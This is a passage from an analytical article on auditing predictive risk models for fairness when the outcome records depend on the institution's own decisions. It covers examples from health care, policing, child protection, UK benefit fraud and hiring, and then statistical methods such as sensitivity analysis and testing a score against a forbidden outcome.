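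Deaths are also rare, so an audit that uses them needs many people. The disability audit in the previous section had 2,000 patients near the enrolment cut-off, 400 of them from group B. Death records would cover all of them, with no non-response. But if 5% of group A died within a year, group B's death rate would have to be about 9% for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longer follow-up would capture more deaths, but later deaths are less informative about how ill people were when the model scored them.

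The most serious difficulty is that treatment affects these measures. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deaths after early antibiotics, which depend on the antibiotics as well as on the infection. If two equally ill people get different care, the one with worse care is more likely to die. Poor access to care therefore increases recorded deaths, even though it reduces diagnoses, so an audit based on deaths can exaggerate how much sicker a disadvantaged group was. A programme that works also makes the people it enrolled look less needy, as it does when need is measured by hospital stays.

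### Triage and acuity ratings

When a patient arrives at an American emergency department, a nurse typically rates how urgently they need attention, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse follows written criteria and assigns the rating before most tests and any diagnosis. In the study of laboratory tests, only about 1% of the Boston visits and 2% to 3% of the Michigan visits had no rating. Because the nurse sees the patient in person, the rating can also reflect an illness that has never appeared in an insurance claim. But it covers only people who come to the emergency department.

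In Boston, nurses put 41% of White patients and 30% of Black patients in the two most urgent categories. The age difference could explain some or all of this gap, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias. Chang and colleagues cite research suggesting that nurses may rate Black and White patients differently for the same medical problem, so they repeated their comparison without matching on the rating and found similar results.

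Admission rates do not settle whether nurses underrated Black patients. Among the paired Boston patients, who had the same triage rating, 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients were admitted. The Black patients may have been slightly less ill at the same rating, which would mean that nurses had not underrated them. Or they may have been equally ill, and doctors were less willing to admit them. An auditor would need to know which explanation is correct before using either the rating or the admission as a measure of need.

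The rating also sets the order in which staff see patients and may influence later decisions. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients in each group are seriously ill. Nurses rate all 60 as urgent in group A but only 50 of the 60 in group B, and they rate nobody else as urgent. Doctors then admit 70% of the patients rated urgent and 20% of the others. A model that correctly estimates the probability of admission from the rating will give every patient rated urgent a score of 0.7 and everyone else 0.2.

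| Patients with a score of 0.2 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 40 | 50 |
| Rated urgent | 0 | 0 |
| Seriously ill | 0 | 10 |

An auditor who used the triage rating as the need measure would find no gap, although a fifth of group B's low scorers are seriously ill. Leaving the rating out of the model might not help, because the model could still learn from tests and treatments that followed the rating, and the admissions it learned to predict would still reflect the nurses' decisions.

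Yang and colleagues describe this problem for hospital prediction models in general. A worried doctor orders an unplanned blood test or asks a specialist for advice, and the model uses these actions as inputs. The same worry can influence the outcome used to judge the model, for instance when researchers date an infection from the first dose of antibiotics. This is not data leakage, because the information was available when the model made its prediction. Yang and colleagues write about accuracy and timing, but the effect on fairness is similar to that of poor access. If staff worry less about equally ill people in one group, both the score and the need measure will be too low for that group.

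Their article is a viewpoint with no data of its own, but it cites evidence that models rely on such signals. One example comes from an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, about the same as guessing. In a similar comparison, the AUC of a newer version fell much less, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that such exclusions also change which patients and predictions are in the test, so the fall does not directly measure the effect of clinical judgement.

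They also describe a way to get a more independent rating. Reviewers read only what was in the record at a given moment, without knowing the model's prediction or the patient's later treatment and outcome. A second reviewer rates a sample of the same cases to check agreement. For a fairness audit, the reviewers should also not see the original triage rating or, as far as possible, the patient's group. This would remove some of the nurse's influence, but reviewers would still depend on what staff chose to measure and record.

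### The four measures compared

| | Laboratory values | Reported symptoms | Deaths | Triage ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly everyone in a survey that tests its whole sample; selected patients in ordinary care | Everyone who answers a survey | Nearly everyone, if the auditor uses national death records | Emergency patients only |
| Dependence on access | Low in a survey, apart from the effects of treatment; high in ordinary care | Low if the auditor asks everyone | Recording does not depend on it, but poor care adds deaths | High, because people must reach the emergency department |
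| Group bias | Some devices and tests may be less accurate for some groups | People may describe the same symptom differently | Little in recording; age and other illnesses affect the risk | Nurses may rate equally ill people differently |
| Timing | Can be close to the date of the score | Can be close to the date of the score | Often years later | On arrival, before most treatment |
| Closeness to need | Close for one disease, but misses others | Close for programmes that relieve symptoms; misses silent disease | Distant, except for programmes that aim to prevent deaths | Close for urgent care; poor for long-term illness |

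## The same problem in policing, child protection, benefits and hiring

Police forces, courts, child protection agencies, benefit offices and employers also use predictive models and tend to check them against records of their own decisions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives examples from hiring, benefits and child welfare. "Need" is the wrong word in most of these fields, but the gap identity still applies if N stands for whatever the model is supposed to predict.

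| Field | What the model should predict | Usual training outcome | Circular audit | Best outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Where crime happens | Crime that police record | Compare predictions with later police records | Surveys of offenders or victims |
| Courts | Reoffending | Re-arrest | Compare scores with re-arrests | Confidential interviews with people who have scores |
| Child protection | Serious harm to a child | Removal from home | Compare scores with removals | Hospital records of injuries |
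| Benefits | Fraud | Errors that investigators find | Compare scores with findings on flagged claims | Blind review of a random sample of all claims |
| Hiring | Performance in the job | Managers' ratings or past hiring decisions | Compare scores with ratings | Output that managers neither rate nor influence |

A high score from a care-management model gets a patient extra help, but one from a fraud model gets a claimant investigated. When a high score is unwelcome, the model is unfair to the group that, at the same score, has *less* of the quantity the model is meant to measure.

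### Drug crime in Oakland

Drug users seldom report themselves, so police mostly find drug crime where they look for it. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how this affects PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug crime reports from 2010 and produced a prediction for every day of 2011. They then estimated drug use in each part of the city from a national health survey and local demographic data.

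Estimated drug use was spread evenly across Oakland. But Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and poor, had 200 times as many drug arrests as other neighbourhoods. The predictive policing algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino areas. An auditor who compared its predictions with later arrests could easily have judged it accurate, because police make arrests where they patrol.

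The estimate of drug use is rough. Nobody surveyed Oakland street by street, and if drug use varies little between demographic groups nationally, this method will produce a fairly even map whatever happens locally. Police also pursue dealers, who may gather in a few places. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference, but they mean that the map of drug use does not show where patrols should go. The study was also a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, did not use predictions that PredPol had given to a police force.

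### Arrests for violent crime

Like COMPAS, other tools that courts use to assess defendants typically predict re-arrest. Some researchers consider arrests for violent crime a fair measure of offending, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. The racial mix of violent offenders, as victims describe them, also roughly matches that of the people arrested.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records include incidents that led to no arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often police arrested the offender.

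| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders far more than the rate for White offenders.

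Suppose a court tool correctly predicts the risk of re-arrest for assault in both Memphis and Nashville, and nobody commits more than one assault. Among people with a 13% risk of re-arrest, 50% in Memphis would commit an assault (0.13 ÷ 0.26), compared with 24% in Nashville (0.13 ÷ 0.54). An audit that checked the tool's predictions against re-arrests would find no gap between the cities.

For drug and traffic offences, the error probably goes in the opposite direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these crimes, which police find largely through their own patrols and stops. If a tool predicts re-arrest for any crime, the two errors partly cancel out, and an auditor cannot tell which is larger.

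These arrest rates are uncertain. The data leave out crimes that nobody reported to police, so the true rates are probably lower. Some agencies may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest, and police sometimes arrest the wrong person. The researchers also used a statistical model to try to isolate the effect of an offender's race, but the direction of the effect changed with the sample of crimes. They conclude that such a model cannot show whether race causes the differences.

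Surveys can record crimes that the police never hear about, but a victim survey cannot cover murder or drug use, and it relies on the victim's impression of the offender. Researchers also usually cannot link its answers to named defendants, so they can use it to estimate offending rates for whole groups but not the within-score gap.

Interviews with scored defendants could measure that gap. However, people have good reasons to hide their crimes, even from an interviewer who promises confidentiality. If one group trusts interviewers less and admits to less, the interviews fail the second condition for an independent measure. A household survey also misses people who are in jail.

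### Child protection and hospital records

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which gives each child a score from 1 to 20 based on records from the child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health systems, among others. Staff investigate by default if the highest score in a report is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger. 24% of reports meet both conditions.

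The model is trained to predict whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that outcome partly because repeated calls could come from custody disputes, and partly because reporting was the most racially disproportionate stage of the process.

Removal from the home is a closer measure of serious harm, but the agency and the courts still decide which children are removed. The developers acknowledge concerns that the model may predict how the system responds to a family instead of how much danger a child is in. Its AUC for removal was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children, but these figures cannot show which of the two it predicts, because the model was trained to predict removal.

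Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues therefore linked the scores to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital, which most children in the county use. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020) reports the results for 47,305 children.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Top 5% of scores | Bottom half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
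| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

This is good evidence that the model identifies children who come to harm. The reports date from April 2010 to May 2016, before the county started using the model, so its scores could not have affected what happened to these children. Caseworkers' decisions could have affected the results, since removing a child from a dangerous home may prevent injuries and make the model look less accurate.

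The evidence on fairness is weaker. The 2019 report gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a later hospital visit for children in high-risk reports with the odds for all other children of the same race.

| Later hospital visit for | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

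The score is a weaker guide to injury among Black children, but these figures do not show how injury rates differ between Black children and others with the same score. If 10% of low-risk children in both groups have an injury, the odds ratios imply injury rates among high-risk children of 13.5% for Black children and 17.4% for others. Black children would then be safer at the same high-risk level. But if the low-risk rate for other children is 5%, their high-risk rate is only 9.0%, and Black children would have higher injury rates at both risk levels. The auditor therefore needs injury rates by race and score.

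The developers included cancer as a check because abuse does not cause it. They found no strong association overall, but among children who were not Black, high-risk reports were more closely associated with cancer than with injuries from abuse. This result (confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43) could be due to chance, based on few cases, or it could mean that the score partly reflects which families use this hospital.

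### Do hospitals and the agency watch the same families?

Hospital records are only partly independent of the agency's decisions. American doctors must report suspected abuse, so an injury can cause the report that produces the score. Two of the four analyses in the 2019 report counted injuries from both before and after the report to the agency. The odds ratios avoid this problem because they cover only later visits. But doctors who can see that a family is already under investigation may examine the child more suspiciously.

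Diagnoses of abuse are more vulnerable to this problem than diagnoses of injury in general, because a doctor has to decide how the injury happened. Physician's Weekly reports on a study of 798,353 injured children in a national trauma database, of whom 7,903 were suspected victims of abuse. Black children made up 33% of the suspected victims, though Black people are 12% of the US population. White suspected victims had more severe injuries, and 9% of them died in hospital, compared with 6% of Black suspected victims.

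One explanation is that doctors suspect abuse at a lower level of injury when a child is Black. Another is differences in poverty and in the hospitals that families use. After adjustment for these differences, the odds ratio for Black children was only 1.10, according to HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates*. Whatever the explanation, an auditor should measure need by all injuries, or only by severe ones such as major fractures, rather than by injuries that a doctor has attributed to abuse. Neither measure will capture neglect that leaves no injury.

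### Benefit fraud and the outcomes a model creates

The Allegheny developers trained their model on 45,801 of 82,211 records because they used only reports that staff had chosen to investigate. This problem is worse for fraud models when staff use the model's own output to choose whom to investigate.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A member of staff reviews each request that the model flags and approves or refuses it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups and how often staff refused the flagged requests. DWP counts a flagged request as a correct referral if staff refused it. A ratio of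 1 means that a group has the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of flagging rates | Ratio of correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

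DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. By that rule, the results for couples and people with an illness are good, while those for older claimants and non-UK nationals need attention. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment but said it would retrain the model.

The rule is poor. If half of the flagged single claimants were correct referrals, only 12% of the flagged couples would be, which is concerning even though the model flags couples less often. The figures for non-UK nationals are less worrying on this measure, because staff refused their flagged requests about as often as those of UK nationals.

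Both readings rely on outcomes that exist only because the model flagged someone. In this invented example, the two groups commit equal amounts of fraud, but the model is better at recognising the kind common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent requests | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged requests | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged requests that are fraudulent | 10 | 50 |
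| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Fraud among requests not flagged | 50 of 980 (5.1%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |

Half of the model's flags in each group are correct, so it passes the audit. The department's files contain five times as much confirmed fraud in group B as in group A, which seems to justify flagging group B five times as often. Yet 50 honest people in group B face an investigation, compared with 10 in group A. If developers retrain the model on the confirmed cases, it will learn even less about fraud in group A.

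The last row shows the problem, but an auditor can fill it in only by investigating people the model did not flag. DWP already sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, mixed with high-risk ones. Staff do not see the risk rating or know that the model made the referral, so the score cannot directly sway their decision. DWP used this sample to calculate that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. Publishing the sample's results for each group would have made a much better fairness audit, but DWP did not do so.

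DWP says it combined the two parts of the sample "in equal proportions". If that means half and half, the fraud rate among flagged requests could be at most twice the rate in the whole sample, so a ratio of 2.9 would be impossible. Presumably the department either weighted the results or picked the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests. Anyone comparing groups would need to state which method the department used.

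Even with a random sample, DWP's staff still decide what counts as fraud. Coston writes that the department's outcome included any inaccuracy in a claim, whether deliberate or accidental. If older or ill people make more honest mistakes, the outcome will overstate their fraud. Blind review will not correct this unless the reviewers separate mistakes from deceit.

### Outside scrutiny of the DWP model

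Outsiders have also examined the model, mostly without better outcome data. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information rules, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The 2025 assessment could cover age but no other legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's equality questions. DWP also warns that reporting an illness is not the same as having a disability in law.

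In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the IMA saw classified information from DWP and was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The care-management algorithm disadvantaged Black patients even though it had no race input.

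In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Unless reviewers also check a random sample of the claims the model does not select, its selections will determine the data used to audit it in the same way.

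### Hiring

An employer wants to know who will do a job well, but its records contain past hiring decisions and managers' ratings, both of which can reflect prejudice. Coston describes a recruiting model at Amazon that penalised applications from women's colleges, and an admissions model at St George's Medical School that learned, from earlier decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. An audit that compared either model's output with past decisions would have given the model a better score for copying them.

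Ratings have the same weakness. Suppose managers rate group B half a point lower than group A for the same work, and a one-point difference in rating normally corresponds to ten sales a month. If a model predicts the ratings correctly, an audit that compares scores with ratings will find no gap, even though people in group B make five more sales a month than people in group A with the same score.

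Sales figures, error counts or production records would show the difference if everyone had the same opportunities. But criterion contamination is a risk if managers decide who gets the best shifts and customers. Comparing people whose work a computer assigns at random would avoid this. Employers also have output records only for people they hired, so, like the fraud findings, these records don't cover applicants the model turned away. To learn about them, an employer would have to hire some applicants regardless of their scores.

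### Distance from the institution

Surveys of drug use and victimisation avoid circularity the most, since they don't depend on a decision by a police officer or a court. They are also the hardest to use in an audit, because researchers can seldom link the answers to individual scores.

Hospital injury records are the best compromise among these examples. A separate institution keeps them for its own purposes, and researchers can link them to each child's score. The records are still connected to the agency, though, because doctors report to it.

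The incident data that Fogliato and colleagues used do not depend on an arrest, but the police still compile them. An employer's output records are no more independent of the employer than incident data are of the police, because managers can influence output even if they do not rate it.

Of these measures, DWP's random sample is the least independent, because the department chooses the cases, supplies the evidence and decides the outcome. But it removes the model's influence over who gets investigated, which none of DWP's published group comparisons does. It would also take the least work to use, because staff have already reviewed the requests, and DWP could break down the results by age and nationality with the data it used in 2025.

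## What an audit can show without an independent measure

Most auditors have only the institution's records. They can still refit the model without the overlapping input, vary the assumed recording error, model need as a hidden quantity, or compare how well the score predicts permitted and forbidden outcomes. Each method relies on an assumption that auditors cannot confirm from the records.

### Refitting without the overlapping input

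When the need measure is one of the model's inputs, the auditor can remove that input, retrain the model with the same method and training outcome, and repeat the audit with the same need measure. If the within-score gap or the need-score correlation changes a lot, the original result depended on that input. This test requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

The earlier score, which gave equal weight to last year's spending and recorded conditions, had a measured gap of 0.44 conditions and a true gap of 1.44. Refitting on spending alone gives a measured gap of 1.00 and a true gap of 2.00. The auditor learns that including recorded conditions had reduced the measured gap by 0.56. The true gap fell by the same amount, because the files omit exactly one condition for everyone in group B. But both measured gaps are one condition too small. The refitted model is also less fair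 than the model in use, so its gap does not describe the deployed score.

Correlated inputs can make the comparison misleading. In the earlier example of two equally weighted inputs, removing the recorded diagnoses (D) lowered the score's correlation with D from 0.87 to 0.50. If a prescription count that nearly copies D is given D's weight, the correlation falls only to 0.85, so the overlap seems harmless.

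The auditor should therefore remove related inputs together, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and procedure codes. But removing more inputs makes the refitted model less like the deployed one.

Refitting also does not correct errors in the training outcome. In a simulation of crime and arrests, Mikhaeil and colleagues trained one model with neighbourhood policing as an input and one without it. Both models' errors in predicting criminal behaviour were correlated with policing, because both learned from arrests.

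### How much error would reverse the finding?

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor assumes a range of possible recording errors and calculates what the true result would be for each. For the within-score gap, the auditor subtracts the assumed difference in average errors from the measured gap.

In the care-management study, Black patients at the enrolment cut-off had an average of 4.8 recorded conditions and White patients had 3.8. This gap would disappear only if White patients' files were missing one more condition per person than Black patients' files, which would make them only 79% as complete (3.8 ÷ 4.8). Given what is known about access to care, that is unlikely, so the finding probably holds despite gaps in the records.

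If people with the same score average 4.0 recorded conditions in both groups, any difference in how complete the two groups' records are means there is a true gap that the audit missed. A finding of no gap in a circular audit is therefore much weaker evidence than a disparity that appears despite the circularity.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how to do this for error rates and applied the method to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among white defendants, 23% of those who were not rearrested had been classed as high risk (the false positive rate), and 48% of those who were rearrested had been classed as low risk (the false negative rate). Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

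Some people reoffend without being caught. The researchers call them hidden recidivists and assumed, for simplicity, that all of them were white and that police arrested nobody wrongly. One can also read the first assumption as describing extra hidden reoffending among white defendants, and the method extends to hidden reoffending in both groups.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 white defendants are rearrested. With the error rates above, COMPAS classes 208 of the 400 as high risk, along with 138 of the other 600. The true error rates depend on how many of those 600 reoffended without being rearrested, and how COMPAS had classed them. The ranges below run from the case where it had classed all of these hidden reoffenders as high risk to the case where it had classed them all as low risk.

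| Hidden reoffenders | True false positive rate | True false negative rate | High-risk defendants who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 48% | 60% |
| 40 | 18% to 25% | 44% to 53% | 60% to 72% |
| 120 | 4% to 29% | 37% to 60% | 60% to 95% |

A disparity can change sign once the other group's rate falls inside the range. Suppose that 64% of Black defendants classed as high risk reoffend, compared with the figure of 60% for white defendants. Fourteen hidden reoffenders among the white defendants classed as high risk would make the two rates equal, and a few more would reverse the disparity.

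The error-rate disparities in the real data are much harder to remove. Fogliato and colleagues found that no amount of hidden reoffending in the range they examined would make both error rates equal across the races. Hidden reoffending cannot even shrink both disparities at once. If COMPAS classed fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, the true white false positive rate is higher than the observed rate, so the false positive disparity narrows, but the false negative disparity widens. Above 52%, the false positive disparity widens and the false negative disparity narrows. Between the two figures, both widen.

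This result bears on a common defence of COMPAS, that its error rates differ only because Black defendants are rearrested more often. If hidden reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, the two groups would reoffend equally often. In most of the scenarios the researchers examined with that percentage, the error rate disparities were larger than in the arrest data.

The researchers also tested calibration, which corresponds to the within-score gap with re-arrest as the measure. COMPAS appeared well calibrated by race. Hidden reoffenders could overturn that finding if they made up 4% of white defendants and had certain scores. At 7%, the tool might fail the calibration test whatever their scores were. With a different statistical test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to overturn the finding if all had a score of 8 out of 10. That number rose to 30 when the researchers limited how many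 could be hidden at each score.

A disparity can be equally fragile. The risk tool the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. That finding would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without arrest, which would mean police missed 6.9% of white reoffenders. If more than 13% of white offenders had reoffended without arrest, the tool could be underestimating the group's risk.

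The auditor has to choose the range of errors to consider, because it cannot be determined from the records. Fogliato and colleagues tried two published methods of estimating the share of white reoffenders missing from the COMPAS arrest data. One gave 12% to 18%, and the other 54% to 55%. Both methods depend on strong assumptions about how predictable reoffending is.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The user draws a causal diagram of the suspected bias, sets a maximum size for the bias and adds any other assumptions. A solver then finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data and these assumptions. They also reviewed standard datasets for fairness research and found that 69% used an imperfect proxy for the real outcome.

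Fawkes and colleagues found that comparisons of selection rates, which do not use the recorded outcome, were the most robust to bias. Measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were the least robust. The within-score gap is one of these measures, so an auditor who uses it has particular reason to report a range.

### When equal error rates hide unequal ones

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a theorem for the opposite situation, where an audit finds equal error rates. Suppose a model flags 80% of people with a recorded illness and 20% of everyone else, in both groups. The records miss 10% of true cases in group A and 30% in group B. According to the theorem, the difference between the groups in the share of true cases flagged is

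(0.80 − 0.20) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.12.

The hidden disparity grows with the difference in recording between groups and with the model's accuracy on the records, so a model that predicts the records more accurately can be less fair.

The proof depends on the assumption that the model flags people with unrecorded illness only as often as it flags healthy people. This assumption generally conflicts with the paper's description of the errors as random among the true cases in each group. If the errors were random, people with unrecorded illness would resemble those with recorded illness, and the model would flag 80% of them too.

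The table compares the two assumptions for groups in which 30% of people are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases missing from the records | 10% | 30% |
| *If unrecorded cases look healthy to the model* | | |
| True cases flagged | 74% | 62% |
| Healthy people flagged | 20% | 20% |
| *If recording is random among true cases* | | |
| True cases flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy people flagged | 17% | 12% |

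The theorem's assumption reasonably describes a shared blind spot, where poor access to care leads to both fewer records and lower scores. Random recording is more plausible when everyone sees a doctor but clerks lose some of the forms.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) supports the lower half of the table. The paper models a firm whose records wrongly label a fixed share of the qualified people in a disadvantaged group as unqualified. A rule that accepted equal shares of the people recorded as qualified in each group also accepted equal shares of the truly qualified, but a rule that equalised false positive rates on the records did not equalise the actual false positive rates. These results do not hold for every kind of labelling error, so an auditor needs to know how the records went wrong before treating equal error rates as reassuring.

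### Modelling need as a hidden quantity

An auditor who knows roughly how often records miss an illness can build that knowledge into a statistical model. The model treats need as an unobserved variable and describes how need produces the records. How accurate the results are depends on how well the model describes this process.

In Mikhaeil and colleagues' model of diabetes, each person has a hidden severity that depends on the inputs and some random variation. A person has diabetes if their severity is above zero, but is diagnosed only if it is above a higher threshold. That threshold depends on insurance and includes a small personal margin for things like reluctance to see a doctor. The model allows no false diagnoses.

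The thresholds cannot come from diagnosis data, so the researchers calculated them from published rates. They used a total diabetes rate of about 14% and the shares of undiagnosed cases given earlier for insured and uninsured people. On the model's severity scale, thresholds of 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people reproduce those shares.

The resulting predictions matched actual diabetes rates in both insurance groups much better than those of ordinary models trained on diagnoses. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but a model trained directly on true diabetes status reached just 86.1%, so there was little more to gain.

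This was a favourable test because the published recording rates came from the same national survey whose blood tests provided the true diabetes status. The study shows that the correction works when the rates are right, but for most other illnesses an auditor has no such survey to take them from.

More data from the same source would not make up for missing rates. In the arrest simulation, arrests rise with policing by an amount α and with criminal behaviour by an amount γ, while behaviour varies with policing by an amount β. The records determine only policing's total effect on arrests, α + βγ. A heavily policed neighbourhood could therefore have many arrests because it has more crime or only because it has more police. Giving the model a wrong value for β made its errors correlate with policing again. The researchers recommend varying such values to see how much the predictions change.

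A second imperfect measure can help if it misses conditions independently of the first. Suppose group B has 100 conditions, and claims and a disease register each independently capture 80 of them. On average, 64 will be in both. The auditor can then estimate the total as 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100, even though neither file is complete. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

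If poor access keeps the same 20 conditions out of both files, both will contain the same 80. The estimate is then 80 × 80 ÷ 80 = 80, and the auditor concludes that the files are complete. If poor access keeps only 10 conditions out of both files, and each file independently misses another 10, the estimate is 90. Adding doctors' notes or prescriptions that omit the same conditions would make the auditor more confident in an estimate that is too low.

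The remedy is to include access in the model as another cause of the records, as the insurance thresholds do. The auditor then needs outside evidence on how strongly access affects each record, or at least one measure that access does not affect.

### Testing a score against a forbidden outcome

Coston proposes a test for whether a score predicts something it should not. The auditor chooses one or more permitted outcomes, such as grades, and a forbidden one, such as race. All must be yes/no outcomes.

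1. Using a separate set of people, fit a curve for each outcome that converts the score into a probability of that outcome.
2. For everyone else, calculate the loss for each outcome. Loss is a penalty that is small when the outcome agrees with a confident prediction and large when it contradicts one.
3. With one permitted outcome, test whether the forbidden outcome has the higher loss. With several, rank the losses for each person and average the forbidden outcome's rank.
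4. Shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how high that average rank could be by chance. If the real average is clearly higher, the score passes.

Coston treats a score that does not pass as inconclusive rather than failed, because the sample may have been too small. The threshold for passing becomes stricter when an auditor tests several models or forbidden outcomes.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three permitted outcomes for 45.7% of people. It did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of people. Retraining the model with a method designed to remove information about race did not change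 that result.

The gender result is convincing because the score predicted gender no better than a coin toss. The race result is harder to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were white. Without using the score, someone could predict a 93% chance of being white for everybody and have an average loss of about 0.25. For first-year grades, which the test splits at the median, the same method gives a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades even if the score were unrelated to race.

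Coston's further test on family income points to the same weakness. The score barely predicted whether a student came from the highest income category, with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for grades. Yet for 92% of people, the loss was lower for income than for grades, and about 92% of people were outside the top category. The evidence of a problem with race is better, because the score's AUC for race was 0.89, but it comes from the AUC and not from the test.

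The same weakness could let a bad health model pass. Suppose the permitted outcome is an illness that 5% of people have and the forbidden one is sex. Uninformed predictions have a loss of about 0.20 for the illness and 0.69 for sex, so a score made of random numbers would pass in a large enough sample. A fairer comparison would measure how much the score improves on an uninformed prediction for each outcome.

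Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest as the permitted outcome. The tool did not pass when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, and it narrowly missed passing when the forbidden outcome was race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston warns that even a pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because a tool can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of offending.

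An audit of need has the same difficulty. Suppose the permitted outcomes are next year's spending, diagnoses and hospital stays, and poor access to care lowers all three for group B. A score that predicts these outcomes well can pass the test when race is the forbidden outcome, even if people in group B are sicker than others with the same score. Adding more permitted outcomes with the same bias does not help. The test can reveal that a score mostly tracks a forbidden characteristic, but passing it does not show that the score tracks need.

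### What an auditor should report

An audit without an independent need measure should report where its measure comes from, what the measure shares with the model's inputs and training outcome, how the measure's errors probably differ between groups, and which conclusions hold across a plausible range of those errors. The table gives this information for the care-management score and for an invented model retrained on recorded conditions.

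| | Care-management score | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of need measure | Chronic conditions in health records | The same |
| Overlap | Last year's diagnosis codes are inputs; the count is not the training outcome | The count is the training outcome |
| Likely group errors | More illness missing from Black patients' files | More illness missing from group B's files |
| Measured gap | 1.0 condition | 0 |
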